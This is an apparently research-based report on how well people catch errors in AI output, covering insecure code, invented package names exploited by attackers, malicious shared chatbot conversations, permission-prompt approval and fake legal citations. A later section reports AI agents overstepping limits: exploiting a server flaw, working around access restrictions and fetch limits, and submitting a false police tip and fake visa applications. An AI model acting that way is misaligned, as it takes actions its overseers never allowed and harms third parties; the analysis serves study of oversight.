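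Only two developers deliberately raised security with Copilot, and their sessions show that noticing a problem doesn't ensure it gets fixed. One asked Copilot to act as a security expert and received code that would have connected to any impostor, along with a note to replace that part before real use. The developer asked it to check again, and Copilot fixed the flaw. The other developer finished the Gmail task and asked for a security review, but stopped without acting on any of Copilot's several sensible recommendations.

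### Developers who question the code

The developers in that experiment knew that security counted. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the task doesn't mention it. They interviewed 15 professional software engineers about security, then observed 14 of them using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The engineers chose from three tasks, such as writing the part of a website that updates a user's profile.

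None of the 14 participants mentioned security in their first request to the AI, although they had just discussed it in an interview. (In another passage, the researchers put the number at 12 of 14.) Only two caught a security problem that the task hadn't pointed out. One saw at once that the profile code accepted whatever identity a visitor claimed, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the AI whether there was anything else to worry about and learned of a risk they hadn't considered. The remaining 12 either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had flaws.

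With only 14 participants, 2 in 14 isn't a reliable estimate of the catch rate for programmers in general. The code was also never going to be used, and one engineer who was satisfied with it said he wouldn't have been satisfied in his actual job. Still, what people said about their habits was a poor guide to what they did. Several described the AI as a junior colleague whose work they had to check, but they didn't consistently raise security with it during the task.

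Other observations suggest that programmers are more critical. In the survey of scientists, some said they read generated code line by line, and one wrote, "I never mindlessly copy-paste". In *How Do Developers Interact with AI?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) had 76 people, most of them recruited from university courses, spend 25 minutes on a programming task. Afterward, participants watched a recording of their screen and labeled what they had been trying to do at each point. The 62 people using AI spent more of their time evaluating suggestions than the 14 working without it. In interviews, several described the AI's code as a draft to try out, adjust or send back for another attempt. One looked up a link from ChatGPT on Google before using it, and the link was correct.

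The people using AI also ran code more often and spent less time reading. Many copied the AI's code, ran it and moved on to the next step if it seemed to work. The researchers didn't assign people to the two groups at random. Those working without AI rarely or never used it for programming, so some of these differences may come from the people rather than the tool.

People who questioned the code could still miss its errors. The researchers had chosen tasks with visible results so that people could see whether their code was correct. Of the 62 people with AI, 32 finished every step, but only 10 got every step right. The other 22 who finished had made or missed at least one error, though time was short and some of the errors may have been their own. One participant spent three minutes looking for a fault in his laptop when the fault was in the AI's code. Another said that ChatGPT was always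 right and that a wrong output must come from a bad prompt.

These studies are more consistent than they seem, because programmers see an error message when code crashes but not when it has a security flaw. The error message gives them a reason to question the AI, while they have to think of security unprompted. People can therefore repeatedly question whether code works without ever asking whether it is safe. The models in these experiments are also much less capable than current ones, which may make fewer security mistakes.

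### Packages that don't exist

Programmers rarely write everything themselves. They install packages, which are bundles of ready-made code, from public registries such as PyPI for the language Python and npm for JavaScript. AI models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and attackers can exploit this in four steps:

1. A model answers a programming question by naming a package that nobody has published. The name usually sounds plausible.
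2. An attacker asks models many such questions, spots the invented name and publishes a malicious package under it.
3. Somebody else asks a similar question, and the model gives the same name.
4. That person installs the package, and the attacker's code runs on their computer.

Security researchers call this slopsquatting. It takes little effort, because anyone with an email address can publish on either registry and neither reviews a newcomer's first upload.

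When an AI recommends a package that doesn't exist, trying to install it produces an error and does no harm. Once an attacker registers the name, the installation succeeds, which the person may take as proof that the AI was right. Looking up the name in the registry has the same weakness, because the package is now listed there. A careful person would have to check who published it, when, and whether anyone else uses it.

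Some models invent packages more often than others. In a study presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 21.7% of the packages that open-source models named didn't exist, compared with 5.2% for commercial models.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 and collected almost 200,000 answers. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages each model named didn't exist. DeepSeek V3.2, the only model with openly available weights, fell within that range, so the big gap between open and commercial models had gone. But the best newer model only matched the best older one. The models answered without looking anything up. An assistant that searches the registry before it answers might rarely make this mistake.

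An invented package name is dangerous only if somebody has registered it. Churilov found that people registered 25 (1.1%) of the 2,282 names the models had invented within about six months. At least one of these packages contained malware, which npm removed. Most of the others had files that Churilov didn't inspect. Some people who register such names are researchers trying to keep attackers from using them.

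Part of this list had accidentally been public for those six months. The public part contained the names that all five models invented, which are the most useful to an attacker. People registered 1 of its 104 names, about the same rate as for the names that had stayed private. The comparison is so small that it can rule out only a large effect.

If models invent 4% of the packages they name, and 1.1% of invented names belong to a real package by the time someone tries to install them, then about 1 recommendation in 2,300 leads to a package that somebody registered after a model made up its name. This assumes that the registered names come up as often as other invented names, but an attacker would choose names that come up more often. For now, most people who try to install an invented package are safe, whether or not they read the AI's answer carefully, because no one has registered the name.

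Careful reading might not help much, because more than half of the 104 package names that all five models invented differ from a real package's name by a single character. The models also suggested at least 23 names under which attackers had published malware that the registries later removed.

### Who downloaded the invented packages?

Two security researchers have registered package names invented by AI models to see whether anyone would install them. Lanyado, who worked at Lasso Security, described the better-known test in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* in March 2024. Several models had repeatedly told people to install a package called huggingface-cli. The AI company Hugging Face has a real tool of that name, but it comes in a package with a different name. Lanyado published an empty package as huggingface-cli and reported more than 30,000 "authentic" downloads in three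 months.

It is hard to know how many of those downloads came from people who had trusted an AI, because registries also attract automated traffic from programs that copy every new package or scan it for malware. To allow for this, Lanyado published a second package with a nonsense name that no one would install on purpose, but gave no figure for its downloads. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 731* and *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, both put the first package's total lower, at more than 15,000, and the article adds that the reason for the downloads is unclear.

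Even after removing the scanners, the number of downloads can be much higher than the number of people who chose to install the package. Companies often have servers that rebuild their software many times a day and may download every package again each time, so one programmer's mistake can produce hundreds of downloads. Some people also got the name from other people. According to The Register's *AI hallucinates software packages and devs download them* (2024), the Chinese company Alibaba told readers to install huggingface-cli in the public instructions for one of its research projects, so those readers were trusting Alibaba. Whoever wrote the instructions may have copied the name from a chatbot or guessed that the package had the same name as the tool.

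The Alibaba case is still the most informative part of the test. Someone put the wrong package in installation instructions, and it stayed there at least until journalists reported it. The mistake was hard to notice because Lanyado's package installed without an error.

The second test involved far fewer downloads. *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* describes how Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, registered the package name react-codeshift on npm in January 2026. An AI had apparently invented the name by blending those of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. By then, 237 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub contained instructions to use the package.

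Almost all of the projects were copies of one original, so that number doesn't show that hundreds of programmers missed the error. In October 2025, somebody added 47 AI-written instruction files for AI agents to the original project, apparently without reviewing them. Around a hundred people then copied the whole project, which takes one click and doesn't require reading it, and one user put the file with the error into more than 30 of their own projects. A few people seem to have worked more closely with the text. One project had a Japanese translation, and in another somebody had replaced the word just before the invented name with an equivalent one. Both kept the invented name, react-codeshift, although software may have made these changes.

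Eriksen recorded about 74 downloads on the first day and attributed them to automated copying and scanning, since unused packages typically get 60 to 100 downloads on their first day and none afterward. Eriksen attributed the 12 downloads over the next five days to AI agents following the instruction files. This is plausible, but download counts don't show who or what was responsible. The tool that runs such packages normally asks permission before downloading a new one, so a person may have approved some of the 12.

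Neither test can provide a catch rate, because people who saw the recommendation and decided against it leave no trace in the registry.

### Malicious commands in shared chats

In December 2025, attackers used ChatGPT and xAI's chatbot Grok to get people to run harmful commands. They had the chatbots write what looked like ordinary technical help but included a command that installed malware. Both chatbots let users share a conversation as a public web page, so the attackers shared theirs and got the pages to appear near the top of Google's search results.

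Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust* describes one victim, whose computer set off an alert at the security company on December 5. The person had searched Google for how to free up disk space on a Mac, clicked on a shared ChatGPT conversation and found numbered steps with assurances that they were safe. They copied a command from the conversation into the terminal and ran it. This launched malware that obtained the computer's password and was built to steal saved logins and cryptocurrency. Huntress' researchers found similar conversations when they searched for other phrases about clearing space, so the attackers were targeting anyone looking for help with a full disk.

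Nagar, Waugh and Ragazzi, of the security company Kroll, investigated a similar case in which the shared ChatGPT conversation gave supposed instructions for fixing a Mac's sound. The attackers had paid for an advertisement to put the conversation at the top of the search results. When the investigators tried to get ChatGPT to produce the same instructions, they got a safety warning instead. The attackers must have found a way around the safeguards, but their victims saw only the finished page, on ChatGPT's real website.

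The harm in these cases came from manipulation rather than from a model's mistake. The victims decided whether to run the command, but they had little to base the decision on. Most people who have to look up how to free disk space can't tell what a terminal command does by reading it. Running terminal commands is also a normal way to fix a computer, so the request wasn't suspicious in itself. The signs people learn to look for, such as a strange web address or a warning from the computer, were missing. A reader could have asked a chatbot in a new conversation what the command did, but only after wondering whether something was wrong.

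Like the report of the man who took bromide, these reports can't show how often people catch the danger, because security companies investigate infected computers and have no reason to hear from anyone who closed the page. If 10 people ran the command, the incident reports would look the same whether 12 people had read the conversation (a catch rate of 17%) or 5,000 had (a catch rate of 99.8%).

Google or OpenAI could presumably count the visitors, but some would have left without running the command out of inertia, perhaps because using the terminal was too much trouble. To account for that, a researcher would have to compare the malicious command with one that was equally awkward to run but did free up disk space.

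## Does a person approving an agent's action screen better than a reader?

Pasting a chatbot's command into a terminal is almost the same as approving that command at an agent's permission prompt, even though the first counts as taking advice and the second as letting an AI act. The fact that readers check a chatbot's text justifies more caution about agents only if readers are better at stopping bad outputs than the people who supervise agents.

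### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports the largest test of approvers. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

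Only 143 of the 1,053 testers refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. Chance probably accounts for no more than about two percentage points either way. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, which suggests that most were recognizably dangerous, although the check may have had information that the testers didn't see. The testers would have added little protection beyond the check, since they refused only 6 of the 116 commands it let through.

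Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. If the researchers chose the timing at random, the long run of prompts probably made testers less careful. Otherwise, part of the drop could reflect who reached 50 prompts, since people who approve everything quickly would get there sooner.

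A command that wiped the test environment would not have damaged anything the testers owned, so some may have noticed the danger and approved it anyway. They might be more careful with their own files. But knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful than usual.

Anthropic also had a reason to welcome a low catch rate, because it published the result while announcing that most new Claude Code sessions would by default use the automated check instead of asking people for approval. That doesn't make the count wrong, but the company decided which commands were "clearly dangerous" and didn't list them. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions before high-stakes changes to live systems, so it seems to expect more from deliberate review than from routine approval.

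### Approving 97% of everything

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but suggests that many users approve them by reflex. The approval rate alone can't show whether they do. Suppose an agent asks for permission 1,000 times and 5 of the commands are dangerous. One person might refuse all 5 and 25 harmless commands, while another refuses 30 harmless ones. Both approve 97% of the prompts, but their catch rates are 100% and 0%. Someone who refused only the 5 dangerous commands would approve 99.5%.

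The 97% approval rate is more useful for estimating how often the testers refused harmless prompts, which Anthropic doesn't report. If nearly all prompts in ordinary use are harmless, users wrongly reject about 3% of them. If the testers rejected harmless prompts at the same rate, they refused dangerous commands about 11 percentage points more often than harmless ones. After 50 prompts, the gap was only about 2 points, so they were barely screening. These estimates are rough because they combine data from two groups doing different work.

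Readers did somewhat better than approvers in the experiments with planted errors. The same gap was about 13 points in Shaw and Nave's first puzzle experiment and 22 points among the Bayreuth investors. Approvers caught less even though their dangerous command was meant to be obvious and the wrong puzzle answers were meant to be tempting. But readers saw errors far more often, which gave them more chances to become suspicious. The tasks are too different to show that approvers are worse than readers, but the results give no reason to think approvers are better.

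Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve, a much higher rate than for single commands. That rate doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they catch, because someone may reject a safe plan to get a simpler design, or approve a plan they like without noticing that one step deletes their backups. To find out whether people screen plans better than single commands, researchers would have to plant dangerous steps in plans, and Anthropic reports no such test.

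People can also object to an agent's work without rejecting it. Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025), in *Sharp Tools*, watched 19 Microsoft developers use the agent in Cursor, a code editor, on 33 real problems in software they had worked on before. The developers followed the agent's work live for 84% of their requests and inspected the changed lines after 67% of the responses that altered code. When dissatisfied, they usually asked for a correction. They rejected changes only 10% of the time and stopped the agent early in 11% of requests, but 52% of their requests for code changes asked the agent to revise something it had already done.

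These developers were probably more attentive than most people who use an agent every day, because a researcher was watching and had asked them to think aloud, and most were new to coding agents. Kumar and colleagues didn't plant any errors, so their figures measure how often developers looked at the agent's work, not how many of its mistakes they caught.

Many people have reduced the number of approval prompts they see. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and Anthropic considers most of these rules broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off. If approvers catch 13.6% of dangerous commands in the other sessions, and such commands are equally common in all sessions, people catch about 10% overall. Gwern Branwen's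 2016 essay predicted that competition would push people out of the approval process, but many of these users have chosen to skip approvals themselves.

Harmful actions also get past approvers in real work. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Flagged sessions are presumably worse than average, so the rate in all sessions is probably much lower. The 6.3% figure also doesn't measure how often approvers catch harmful actions, because it excludes the ones they refused.

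### How approving differs from reading

There are several reasons to expect readers and approvers to behave differently, but researchers have measured few of them.

| Difference | Reader of advice | Approver of an agent's action | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the act | The reader | The agent, once the person lets it proceed | No direct comparison |
| Effort needed to proceed | Anything from one paste to weeks of work | Usually a click or key press | No direct comparison |
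| Number of decisions | Usually a few per hour | Sometimes dozens per hour | Approvers' catch rate after few and many prompts |
| What the person sees | Usually the whole recommendation | Often one step | Rejection rates for plans and single steps, but not catch rates |
| Time before the effect | Seconds to months | Usually seconds | No direct comparison |

Neither advice nor an agent's command takes effect if the person does nothing. But an approver who does nothing holds up the agent's work, which gives them an immediate reason to say yes, whereas a reader can just forget the advice. In the UK trial of personal advice, about a quarter of participants hadn't followed the chatbot's advice two to three weeks later, while Claude Code's users refuse only 3% of permission prompts. Much of that gap may be due to inertia rather than screening, so even a reader who judges outputs no better than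 an approver could act on fewer harmful ones.

Carrying out advice might also help people notice errors in it. Someone who follows bad instructions for repairing a boiler has to find each part and may discover that one doesn't exist, while an approver doesn't work through the task. The reader's advantage mostly disappears when the advice is a command to paste. Nobody seems to have tested the difference by giving people the same bad output once as advice and once as a permission request.

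The best evidence concerns the number of decisions. Anthropic estimates that developers make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day in response to permission prompts. The drop in refusals from 17% to 5% suggests that making so many decisions makes approvers less careful, but it doesn't show whether readers would do any better after reading 50 chatbot answers in a row.

An approver who sees only one step may think a dangerous action is reasonable. For example, a prompt to delete a folder may not show whether the agent has already copied its contents, so the approver can't tell whether they would be lost. But an approver has several chances to stop a harmful plan with several steps. If a plan had five steps, each as recognizably dangerous as the commands in Anthropic's test, an approver who judged each one independently would refuse at least one about 52% of the time. In practice the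 rate would probably be lower, because some steps look harmless and a person who approves the first is likely to approve the next.

In the Microsoft study, developers who gave the agent one part of a problem at a time succeeded more often than those who handed over the whole problem. Kumar and colleagues point out that working in parts lets people catch mistakes earlier. The developers chose their own approach, though, so the more successful ones may have differed in other ways. They also chose the parts, which gave them a better idea of where each step was leading than someone who sees only the agent's next command.

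The delay before advice takes effect gives a reader time to look something up or change their mind. An approver can take as long as they like before answering, but has little time afterward. Experiments with time pressure, such as Shaw and Nave's, don't measure the value of this delay, because they limit the time for making the decision, not the time between the decision and its effect. People also don't always use the extra time, as the bromide case showed.

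### Agents that act without asking

When an agent doesn't ask for approval and no software stops it, people catch none of its mistakes before it acts. They can only discover the mistakes later and try to limit the damage.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, describes several such mistakes. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

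Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a July 18 test that had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model submitted a tip suggesting that it might have information about a case. Izvestia Ukraine's *Під час випробувань ШІ Claude Haiku самовільно подав 20 фейкових заявок* (2026), citing a Bloomberg report, says the model then described remembering someone near the scene who matched the description, although the site did not describe a suspect.

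The tip was marked as spam in the police site's records and never reached investigators. Software may have marked it, so this isn't evidence that a person caught the error. Anthropic found the tip in late September while rechecking test results and told the police on October 7, 81 days after Claude had sent it. A detective who received the tip wouldn't have known that an AI wrote it, and couldn't have asked a follow-up question because the form had no contact details.

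Claude also filed 20 applications for US visas on the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The department hadn't processed any of them when the problem was discovered, so we can't tell from this case whether its officials would have recognized them as false. But if somebody had noticed the May application promptly, they might have prevented the other 19.

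Reviews after the fact can miss problems too. In January 2026, Claude gained unauthorized access to a real system, but Anthropic didn't discover the incident until August because its first search missed the relevant records (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). None of these cases gives a catch rate for later review, because nobody can count the mistakes that reviewers never found.

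An agent could make up for the lack of a person by checking its own work. In *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, Shan (2026) tested whether AI coding assistants look for evidence that software is genuine before installing it. Shan made modified copies of six real research projects. Most copies included files such as a digital signature or a record of how the software was built. In each of 1,920 trials, an assistant running one of three models received a copy and a request to install it.

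In the 1,344 trials where Shan had added such files, the assistant opened one only 8 times (0.6%) before deciding whether to install the software. Opening a signature file doesn't establish that the signature is valid, and no assistant ran a command to check one. In 384 of these trials, the signature or build record came from the wrong source, as it might in a forged release, and the assistant opened it in only one of them. More capable models did no better in a smaller set of extra trials. Claude Fable 5, the most expensive, opened none of the files in 50 trials.

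The audit covers one kind of check on six projects. The assistants were also installing a copy that the user had supplied, so they had some reason to trust it. A package from a public registry might call for more suspicion. Shan didn't test people on the same task, and many programmers probably don't check signatures either.

In half of the main trials, the assistant had to request approval before running each command, and a script granted all 4,498 requests. The assistants opened one of the files before deciding in 3 of 960 trials with the approval step and 6 of 960 without it, so the step didn't make them check more. A person answering those requests would have been wrong to assume that the assistant had already verified the software.

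## When do people catch bad output, and what helps them?

People have caught thousands of errors in AI-written legal filings. Chatbots asked for a legal argument sometimes cite court decisions that don't exist, or real ones that don't support the point. Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such citations. It had reached 2,334 decisions by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

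### Invented court cases

In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers for a man suing an airline filed a brief that cited at least six decisions ChatGPT had made up. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the man's lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

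The people who filed these documents could have looked up the citations first, but others did it instead. Stanford CIS, a center at Stanford Law School, published an analysis of 114 US cases in which opposing lawyers, the court or both found errors in a lawyer's filing that they suspected came from AI. Opposing lawyers often find the fake cases and judges sometimes do, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*.

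Opposing lawyers and judges have better reasons to check a brief's citations than the person who filed it. Opposing lawyers can discredit the other side by exposing a fake citation, and judges have a duty to get the law right, whereas the person who filed the brief wanted the citation to be real. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) notes that lawyers also commonly blame a lack of time for not checking.

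Opposing lawyers can miss fake citations too. Judges preparing for a New York appeal noticed that a brief cited at least three apparently fictitious cases and misrepresented ten others, according to UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*. Two lawyers on the other side hadn't raised these problems. One told the court she had read the brief but hadn't focused on that part because it wasn't her client's issue.

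The Volokh Conspiracy's *Obligation to Cite-Check the Cases Cited by the Other Side* (2026) includes that exchange, along with a Minnesota case in which a lawyer admitted not having reviewed the cases the other side cited. The judge found the fake cases only after the hearing, by looking up the key decisions. The post's author had at first thought that lawyers needn't check every citation, because checking costs their clients money even with good software. Two US judges have also published faulty rulings after relying on AI.

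The database can't provide a catch rate because it leaves out fakes that nobody noticed. New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 376 in the third, which Charlotin attributes largely to better AI models. Some of the remaining errors may also be harder to notice, because a real case cited for a point it doesn't support will pass a quick search.

### Bug reports written by AI

Software maintainers do similar screening when strangers send them reports of security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data, wrote on daniel.haxx.se (2025) that about 20% of the year's reports to the project were AI slop, meaning worthless AI-generated text. By early July, only about 5% of all the year's reports had turned out to describe real vulnerabilities.

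A maintainer who rejected every report would therefore have been right about 95% of the time. The hard part was finding the few real flaws, because maintainers had to investigate the false reports too. The figures don't show what share of the real flaws maintainers wrongly dismissed.

Stenberg tried to get people to check their reports before sending them. According to LWN, a news site about free software, curl added a form that asked whether they had used AI. This worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only somewhat. In January 2026 curl stopped paying rewards for reports because it was receiving so many low-quality AI-generated ones.

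The slop had practically disappeared by spring 2026, but screening didn't get easier. In a May post quoted by Willison (2026), Stenberg said that curl was receiving more than one report a day, at least four times the 2024 rate, and that their quality was higher than ever. Stenberg was also working longer hours than ever. Maintainers of other projects, including the text editor Vim, described the same change, according to etn.se's *New problem*. Stenberg complained on daniel.haxx.se that AI-written reports now run to hundreds of lines, so each one takes longer to read.

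Curl's maintainers confirmed five of the 45 AI findings in one batch as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and judged three not to be bugs. In the remaining finding, the AI recommended replacing correct code with a version that would have created the vulnerability it warned about, as Stenberg explained on daniel.haxx.se (2026). The maintainers rejected that change, but someone who knew the code less well might have accepted it as a security fix.

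### Good answers that people didn't use

People also leave good advice unused, which can look like caution. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports the Oxford trial of chatbots in medical decisions, which had 1,298 UK participants, all adults. Each participant read one or two of ten scenarios written by doctors and imagined being the patient. They listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose one of five responses, from staying home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a chatbot, based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would, usually a search engine or a trusted website.

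Given the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right response 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right response less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing a response, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of chatbot users named one, for example, about 47% of the control group would have.

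Some of the loss happened before the model gave any advice. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers examined closely, the participant's first message left out important information. Even so, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% to 73.2% of conversations, about twice as often as participants named one in their final answers.

The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. If everything on their lists came from the models, they left out about 44% of the wrong suggestions and 31% of the right ones. These rates are approximate because some participants probably added ideas of their own. The 13-point difference suggests that participants screened the advice, but only weakly, although a study that counted only the wrong suggestions would have made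 them look fairly careful.

The trial took place in 2024, and today's models would probably make fewer wrong suggestions. A better model might also ask about a symptom the user forgot to mention. These improvements would help people get good advice, but they wouldn't necessarily make people better at rejecting bad advice.

### How much work it takes to check

People are more likely to catch an error when checking the answer is much easier than working it out themselves. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this in five studies with 731 people, who solved mazes with an AI's help. When a maze was hard, showing the AI's route made people less likely to accept a wrong answer, since tracing a route is much quicker than finding one. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, also conclude from this research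 that explanations reduce overreliance when checking is easy compared with doing the task alone.

A lawyer with a good database can check whether a case exists in a minute or two, which helps explain why courts find so many fakes. People who represent themselves often have no such database. They account for 885 of the 1,492 US cases in Charlotin's collection, according to an October 2026 count by the legal data company Vaquill (2026). Free tools can help them, and *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes several from the nonprofit Free Law Project.

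AI can also make checking harder. Liu and colleagues had eight ChatGPT models, released between 2023 and late 2025, draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts. The older models mostly cited famous cases, which a lawyer might recognize. The newer ones cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, so a reader had more cases to look up and was less likely to know any of them already.

When checking is hard, even a lot of effort may not help. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, the freelancers gave a first opinion, read an answer from GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They knew the AI was usually but not always right. Those who received no further help got 74% of the questions right, while copying the AI every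 time would have scored 75%.

The research also made participants more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. They may have found it easier to look for evidence that the AI was right than to work out where it had gone wrong. Participants did no better than the AI, even though each answer cost the researchers at least $17.50.

### What the reader already knows

Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed data from an earlier experiment by other researchers, in which people with a chatbot answered difficult questions better than either people or the chatbot alone. On factual questions, participants were less likely to be right if they had exchanged more than one message with the chatbot. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants answered the questions they knew and trusted the chatbot on the rest, rather than exposing its errors by questioning it.

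People probably also sent more messages about the questions they found hardest, so the extra messages may not have caused the errors. But if the explanation is right, people succeeded because they had knowledge the model lacked. Newer models contain more knowledge, so readers have fewer chances to correct them this way. Readers may still know private facts, such as what a client said yesterday, that no model could have been trained on.

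### Errors that look wrong

Some mistakes are obvious even to a reader who doesn't know the right answer. In the Oxford trial, one chatbot gave a participant in the UK part of an American phone number and then recommended calling Australia's emergency line.

Another error in the trial was far more dangerous and harder to notice. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Comparing the replies would have revealed the error, but each participant saw only their own.

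People can sometimes expose a contradiction by asking more questions. In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people each discussed four hard questions with GPT-3.5, which had answered one of the four wrongly in advance. Participants still reached the right answer in 72 of these 192 cases. In 20 of the 72 conversations, the model had switched to the right answer. In 40 others, people got it to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from what it told them, or both.

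Questioning the model worked for about a fifth of its wrong answers (40 of 192). Recchia and colleagues doubt it would work against a model whose mistaken beliefs are consistent, or one that deliberately deceives. In both cases, further questions might produce only more support for the wrong answer.

### Tired readers and rare errors

People get worse at spotting problems the longer they watch for them. In experiments published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a clock face for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, testers likewise refused far fewer dangerous commands late in a session. Neither result shows how much of the decline comes from tiredness rather than boredom or habit.

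People also miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

The effect may come partly from careless button-pressing. Someone who has pressed "nothing there" dozens of times may press it again before noticing the tool they are searching for. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff largely removed the effect by letting people correct their last response. But later experiments with harder images found the effect even when people could correct themselves.

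Doctors seem to have the same problem. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a screening clinic over several months. In the clinic, where cancer is rare, radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Radiologists who read the same set in a laboratory, where half of the cases had cancer, missed 12%.

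None of these people were checking AI output, but the results suggest what might happen as AI makes fewer mistakes. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and readers miss 12% of the errors, so 12 get through. If a better model gives only 10 wrong answers but readers miss 30% of them, 3 get through. The better model is still safer, but a 90% drop in errors has led to only a 75% drop in the errors that get through.

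In experiments with planted errors, researchers often make a third or half of the answers wrong, so the catch rates they measure may be higher than those in everyday use.

### Readers in a mental health crisis

A mental health crisis can weaken people's judgment just when bad advice is most dangerous. *Probabilistic judgements in deluded and non-deluded subjects* (Huq, Garety and Hemsley, 1988) tested how much evidence people with delusions want before they reach a conclusion. The experimenter showed participants two jars of colored beads, one with mostly one color and one with mostly another, then hid the jars and drew beads from one until the participant felt sure which jar it was. People with delusions needed fewer beads to decide than the other participants.

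Many later studies found the same tendency to reach conclusions quickly, though differences in general reasoning ability may explain part of it. Someone with this tendency may not look for a second opinion when a chatbot agrees that the neighbors are spying on them. The reply will also seem plausible to them, because it confirms what they already believe.

Judging advice correctly may not protect a suicidal person, since they may understand that information is dangerous and want it for that reason. The model or another person, such as a friend who sees the conversation, then has to protect them.

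Nobody has measured how often people in crisis catch bad output, though many of them use ChatGPT. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and measure.

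### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

People who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's have something to compare it with. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this design and two others with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. The other two made people wait for the AI's advice or ask to see it. Together, the three designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation immediately. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a company might be reluctant to use them.

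Giving their own answer first can also make people reject good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who had to record their own findings first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. This greater resistance to advice raises both the catch rate and the wrongful rejection rate.

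Participants in both of Recchia and colleagues' experiments also gave a first answer. Doing so didn't help them outperform the AI, probably because most knew too little about the topics for their first answer to be a useful comparison.

### Explanations

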